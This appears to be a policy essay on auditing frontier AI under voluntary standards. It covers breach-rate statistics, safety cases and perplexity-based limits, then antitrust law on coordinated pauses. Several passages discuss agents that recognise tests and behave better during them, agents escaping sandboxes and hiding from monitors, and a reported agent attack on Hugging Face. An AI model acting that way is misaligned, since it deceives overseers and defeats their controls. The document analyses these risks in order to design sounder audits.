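A model that commits no breaches in a test may still commit some later. Let *p* be the chance of a breach in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A common way to set an upper limit on *p* is to find the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would happen less than one time in twenty.

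With 300 clean runs, a developer can therefore claim a breach rate under 1%. The 3,000 runs in the table would support a claim of under 0.1%. To claim a rate under 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean runs.

A breach rate of 1% could be far too high. If a company's staff gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day, that rate would allow 100 breaches a day. Most might be trivial, such as opening the wrong folder, but a few could be serious. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow about one breach every ten days.

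Showing that the rate is so low takes a lot of computing. A developer that ran 1,000 hour-long tasks at a time would finish 300,000 in under two weeks, but day-long tasks would take 300 days. Testing becomes slower as developers give their agents longer tasks.

The developer could also get a clean record by luck. If it tested 20 slightly different versions of a model, each with a true breach rate of 1%, it could expect about one of them to complete 300 clean runs. To prevent this, the standard should make developers set the number of runs in advance and report every attempt. An auditor could check the report against the computer logs. Allowing one breach would make a model that meets the limit less likely to fail by chance, but the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, so a claim of under 1% would take roughly 475 runs instead of 300.

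The formula also assumes that one run doesn't affect another. OpenAI's agents broke that assumption when they worked together to attack Hugging Face. A test of 300 agents that can talk to one another may be closer to a single trial than to 300. Rewording one task 300 times has a similar problem, because the model may respond in much the same way each time.

### Agents that recognise a test

Even after 300,000 independent runs, an auditor knows only how the agent behaves under the conditions tested. An agent that never exceeds its permissions when editing spreadsheets might still exceed them when managing a computer network. More realistic tasks would help, unless the agent can distinguish a test from real work and behaves better during the test.

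Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify records of both. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

In August 2026 Transluce reported that models also change their behaviour depending on who they think they are talking to. On the same tasks, models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason longer and more critically when they thought they were talking to employees of AI companies. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average. That is somewhat reassuring, but a small average could hide a large change in rare, dangerous behaviour.

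Test results could be badly misleading even if an agent recognises only some of the tests. An agent might recognise nine tests out of ten and behave perfectly in them, but break its limits in 5% of all other runs. Its breach rate in testing would be 0.5%, so it would have about a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a breach. If it did, the developer could claim a breach rate under 1%, when the rate in real work was 5%. An agent that recognised every test would pass no matter how many runs the standard required.

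In its September training guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible but hard to audit. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they knew who was asking, but Steinhardt says this is no longer visible in newer ones. A drop in such mentions could mean that models recognise fewer tests or that they recognise them without saying so.

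Chiodo's samples of real use could help show when a test is unreliable. If an auditor found three breaches in 1,000 records of ordinary internal work and none in 3,000 similar test runs, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the auditor would have good reason to distrust the test. But this method finds breaches only after they happen, so it suits frequent small breaches better than rare disasters.

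### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer breaks a general claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so the case doesn't depend on a single test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case makes the developer responsible for justifying its decision and gives an auditor a specific argument to challenge.

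On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Its guidelines also call for tamper-proof records and monitoring that can pause a run automatically, but they don't cover what happens after training. Mowshowitz isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

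By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. It now thinks that models should be trained without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the training system. It also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, because the July attack showed that a sandbox alone isn't enough.

Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the testing a developer needs. To show directly that an agent escapes unnoticed less than once in 100,000 runs, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs. A safety case could split this claim in two. First, 3,000 clean runs would show that agents escape the sandbox less than once in 1,000 runs. Then, if the monitor caught all of 300 staged escapes, that would show it misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100,000 after 3,300 trials.

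This works only if the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. An agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be unusually good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the real escapes, the rate of undetected escapes would be 1 in 2,000, fifty times what the developer claimed. An auditor should test the monitor against agents that have actually escaped the sandbox, as well as against staged escapes.

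A safety case can also fail because the people who wrote it never seriously considered that the system might be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, and an outside adviser had signed off on the work. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review later found that the case was full of errors and that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Frontier developers could easily make the same mistake when they are eager to start the next training run.

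### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree to stop at a certain level of capability until they can understand and monitor their models better. Altman supported the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Developers could set the first limit before agreeing on what makes a model safe.

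In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests basing the limit on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7, equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

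A small drop in the score can bring a large change in ability. When OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, equivalent to choosing between 2.1 tokens, they began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and current alignment audits to work less well.

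Pachocki wants the standard to state what developers must achieve before they pass the first limit. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But someone would have to decide whether the new monitor was good enough, which would reopen the dispute over how to measure safety. Stopping at the limit would give researchers more time to settle it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed neither a figure for the first limit nor a date.

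Perplexity is also hard to audit. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, and Pachocki accepts that comparison is a problem. Developers train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. An outside body could remove part of the difficulty by scoring every model on a secret collection of text, per character instead of per token. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures currently come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

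A more serious weakness, which Pachocki also admits, is that perplexity leaves out improvements made after the first phase of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. A developer close to the limit could also worsen its model's score, without losing much ability elsewhere, by leaving out training text that resembles the test.

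Pachocki uses perplexity as a rough guide to when new abilities might appear. Google DeepMind researchers correctly objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, but he doesn't use it to measure accuracy. Any limit that developers could rely on would probably have to be based largely on the other measurements he mentions.

By 1 December Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, as part of common safety standards. Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI says its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety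 reason to want rivals to stop at the same point.

### The Appia Foundation's criteria

Another project aims to make existing standards easier to audit. On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that OpenAI helped found Appia and that the new foundation will turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. According to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI*, Appia's specifications have one layer that contains requirements and guidance, and another that helps assessors apply them.

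This could help with ISO/IEC 42001's rule on documenting tests. Appia could specify that the records must include the model version, the number of runs and every breach. Two auditors would then be more likely to reach the same verdict, and readers could compare their reports. But the standard doesn't set a pass mark, so Appia would have to choose one itself, with the same gaps in knowledge as any other committee.

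### Models that change faster than standards

Even when experts agree, they may take too long to write a standard. An enquiry draft from late 2025, when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's current model, would be published in late 2027 if it moved at the pace of ISO/IEC 42006. OpenAI's perplexity score, which had barely moved since GPT-4, began to improve again with the version after GPT-5.2. By late September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it.

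The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a committee doesn't need to rewrite the whole standard for every new model. The 3/*n* bound will still be correct in ten years, and developers will still need to keep honest records and report every test. Tasks and thresholds will go out of date much sooner, but a standards body could put them in an annex that a small technical group revises every quarter, the pace Hassabis suggested for his tests.

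That group would have a lot of power and little time to consult anyone outside the industry. The full committee could keep some control by letting the group make a test stricter immediately but requiring a full ballot to make one easier.

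## Companies that stay outside, and the competition law problem

A voluntary standard, even one with good tests, does not constrain a developer that never adopts it. A standards committee can also write rules that its members' rivals can't afford to meet. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because stricter rules give companies more reason to stay out, and pressure to join hurts companies that can't afford to comply.

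Suppose six developers each cause an average of one serious accident per century, for a total of six, and a standard halves the rate for those that follow it. If all six adopt it, the total falls to three. If only three do, it falls to 4.5. But if customers move to the three outsiders, and these double their accident rate as they rush to serve them, the total rises to 7.5, which is worse than having no standard. Nobody knows whether outsiders would react this way. They might instead copy the cheaper parts of the standard.

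### Who is in and who is out

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding SAFA. Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined them in signing the Accord. A third group formed in November, when Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed the Paris call along with ten AI companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong. BetaKit points out that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these promises.

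| | SAFA | The Accord | The Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| **OpenAI** | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| **Google** | Founder | Signed | Not signed |
| **Meta** | Not expected in the first round | Signed | Not signed |
| **Mistral** | No role reported | Not signed | Signed |
| **Cohere** | No role reported; its head objects | Not signed | Signed |

Of these six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI are in all three, and even they can decline a particular test. Britain's AI Security Institute had no power to require Anthropic to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the company decided not to submit it, the first time this had happened with a major model.

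The largest gap is among developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) so that anyone can run or change the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of these models, and no Chinese company signed the Accord. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that open-model developers will also struggle to take part in writing SAFA's standards.

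Rules written without these developers could easily shut them out later. For example, a clause might require developers to monitor how customers use a model and to be able to switch it off. OpenAI can do this because its main models run on computers it controls, but a developer that has published its weights can't, however careful it is. The rules could instead require every developer to test what its model can do after someone has tried to strip out the safeguards. Both kinds of company could run that test, although an open model might fail it more often.

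Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, argues that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, which "will not adopt the same constraints". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times instead expects American rules to hurt China. Alberto quotes its claim that Amodei's plan for a slowdown was meant to "exclude China" from the global governance of AI in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Sacks's argument is strongest against limits on how fast developers may improve their models and weaker against rules on safe testing, since a Chinese rival gains little when an American developer disconnects its test machines from the internet.

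### A promise that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a safety commitment. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

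A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful one takes the lead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a chance to deliberate. Anthropic added that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, because it lets the company keep selling better models.

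If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one could have a significant lead. In a close race nobody would have one, so nobody would have to pause, even though that is when developers are most tempted to skimp on safety. The condition is also hard to audit unless the policy defines how to measure a lead.

Competition doesn't rule out every pause. OpenAI stopped some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, but that pause lasted two weeks and followed a public embarrassment. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer stopped.

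### Why rivals can't simply agree

The obvious solution, a promise among developers to all stop at the same point, could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", which means courts won't consider any justification.

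An agreement to limit output is usually in the second group. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price goes up and customers pay more. A court would see an agreement among three developers to delay their next models as similar, even if their motive is safety.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, shows how the competition law risk depends on the design of the agreement. He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model if it fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

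- If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's product.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might find it illegal per se.

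Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but they would also give a prosecutor clear evidence of an agreement between competitors.

The developers might not be able to use safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But few company lawyers would want to test this. A company that loses an antitrust case has to pay private plaintiffs three times the damage it caused,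 and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

Much of what a standards body does is safer than this. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A shared method for counting sandbox escapes would resemble the second. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models. As described, the contract wouldn't restrict what either company can release.

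### A letter about boilers

Writing a standard can also break antitrust law if a company uses the process against a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The society (ASME) required such a device in its boiler code. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades, but in 1971 it lost an important customer to a small rival, Hydrolevel, whose device had a short time delay.

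A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that the delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

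The Supreme Court held ASME liable because its volunteers had appeared to outsiders to act with its authority, even though ASME hadn't approved the scheme or profited from it. The court reasoned that a standards body that could be held liable in this way would supervise its volunteers better.

SAFA could face the same problem when it interprets an existing standard, which takes far less paperwork than writing a new one. Suppose a smaller developer asks whether its method of monitoring agents satisfies a clause, and an engineer on loan from Google writes the answer. If the interpretation is unfavourable, the developer could lose its customers without any vote on the text.

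### A vote about plastic pipes

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about a vote on an industry standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities copy into law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether the code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Allied Tube was the country's largest maker of steel conduit.

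Allied and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The companies paid for the recruits' memberships and travel, and group leaders at the meeting used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the recruits. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

A maker of plastic conduit sued Allied, which argued that antitrust law protects people who lobby the government, and that persuading the association counted as lobbying because so many governments adopt its code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body with no official authority, and its members included companies with money at stake. Allied was not protected from liability by having followed the association's rules.

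AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a strict law with little antitrust risk, even if the law would hurt their rivals. They have much less protection if they pack a private committee with supporters to get the same rule, even if they expect Congress to adopt it later.

### What the 2004 act protects

After *Hydrolevel*, standards bodies worried that one dishonest volunteer could bankrupt them. In 2004 Congress passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, which requires courts to judge their standards work under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. A body that notifies the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work also pays only actual damages, not triple, if it loses an antitrust case. Both protections cover writing a standard, interpreting it and using it to assess products.

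The act has three important limits:

- It covers only bodies that meet roughly the same criteria as in OMB's Circular A-119, so a committee run by three developers probably wouldn't qualify.
- It doesn't cover the companies that take part. ASME would benefit from it today, but McDonnell & Miller wouldn't. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore face triple damages even if SAFA itself didn't.
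- It doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, or exchanges of commercial information that the standard doesn't require.

An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives similar protection to joint research. Three developers could probably use it to run a shared laboratory that studies why AI agents escape. It would help much less with a promise to delay a release, and the law firm Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.

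### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He admitted that some of this would be legally difficult. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wanted the government to grant a "narrow waiver" to let rivals hold some kinds of safety talks.

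It is hard to tell how narrow this waiver would be. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Conversations about safety need far less protection than a slowdown. Holland & Knight reads Amodei's proposal as potentially including limits on training compute and on how far developers let AI improve AI.

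A few days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, but his agency would help decide whether to challenge an agreement. In August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had praised competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious", pointing to their nearly weekly releases, which a slowdown would make less frequent.

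Critics with quite different politics share his suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would crush new companies. Cohere co-founder Aidan Gomez objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. But Cohere signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so Gomez evidently accepts common standards and objects mainly to who controls them.

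Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts agreed, pointing out that the authorities already allow competitors to share information about cybersecurity. Lehane is probably right about talks, but in November OpenAI proposed that developers agree to stop at certain levels of capability, which is much closer to a limit on output.

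An informal promise from the FTC not to sue wouldn't fully solve the problem, because customers, rivals and states could still sue. The Justice Department and the FTC are consulting on new guidance about cooperation between competitors, and Felstead wants the guidance to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Congress could do more by requiring developers to stop at a certain threshold, because they would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

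On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He had already written in September that regulation covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Legislation would solve the antitrust problem and bring in American developers that refuse to join, but it could still shut out smaller rivals. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic is lobbying for the rules to cover any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Start-ups that adapt an open-weight model of that size might have to follow all the rules. Sacks is a committed opponent of such regulation, but his objection to the threshold is sound if he is right about the number.

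### Rules that make exclusion harder

A threshold based on what a model can do, like the benchmark scores that Hassabis proposes, would avoid much of this dispute. A standards body would still need a rule for adapted models. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

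Open membership would let Meta, Cohere or a Chinese developer join on the same terms as the founders. The body should also certify companies that don't join, so that a developer can prove its model is safe without helping to fund its competitors' organisation. But open membership alone would have made the steel companies' tactics easier. ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies, therefore normally limits any one interest group to a third of the committee for a safety standard. Under that limit, frontier developers could hold at most ten seats on a committee of 30. The other seats might go to customers, independent researchers, and companies that run computer networks an AI agent could attack.

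Fees matter because an audit costs roughly the same to carry out whatever the client earns. A $10 million audit costs a developer 0.1% of its annual revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 25% if it earns $40 million. The body could charge in proportion to revenue and use the surplus to pay for smaller companies' audits. If it also published the fees, outsiders could see whether it was charging the founders' rivals more.

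Public supervision would reduce both the legal risk and the temptation to abuse the process, but only if officials actually exercised it. In North Carolina, dentistry was regulated by a board made up mostly of practising dentists. The board told beauticians and other non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law, even though it was a state agency, because the state hadn't actively supervised that decision.

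The Defense Production Act is one model for closer federal supervision. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence or emergencies, and gives companies an antitrust defence for actions they take under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricted competition less would not achieve the purpose. In 2020 the government used the act to let rival suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. It isn't clear whether the act could cover a slowdown in AI, but Congress could write similar conditions into a narrow antitrust waiver. Officials could attend the developers' meetings, keep a record and end the agreement if the talks moved from safety to prices or customers.
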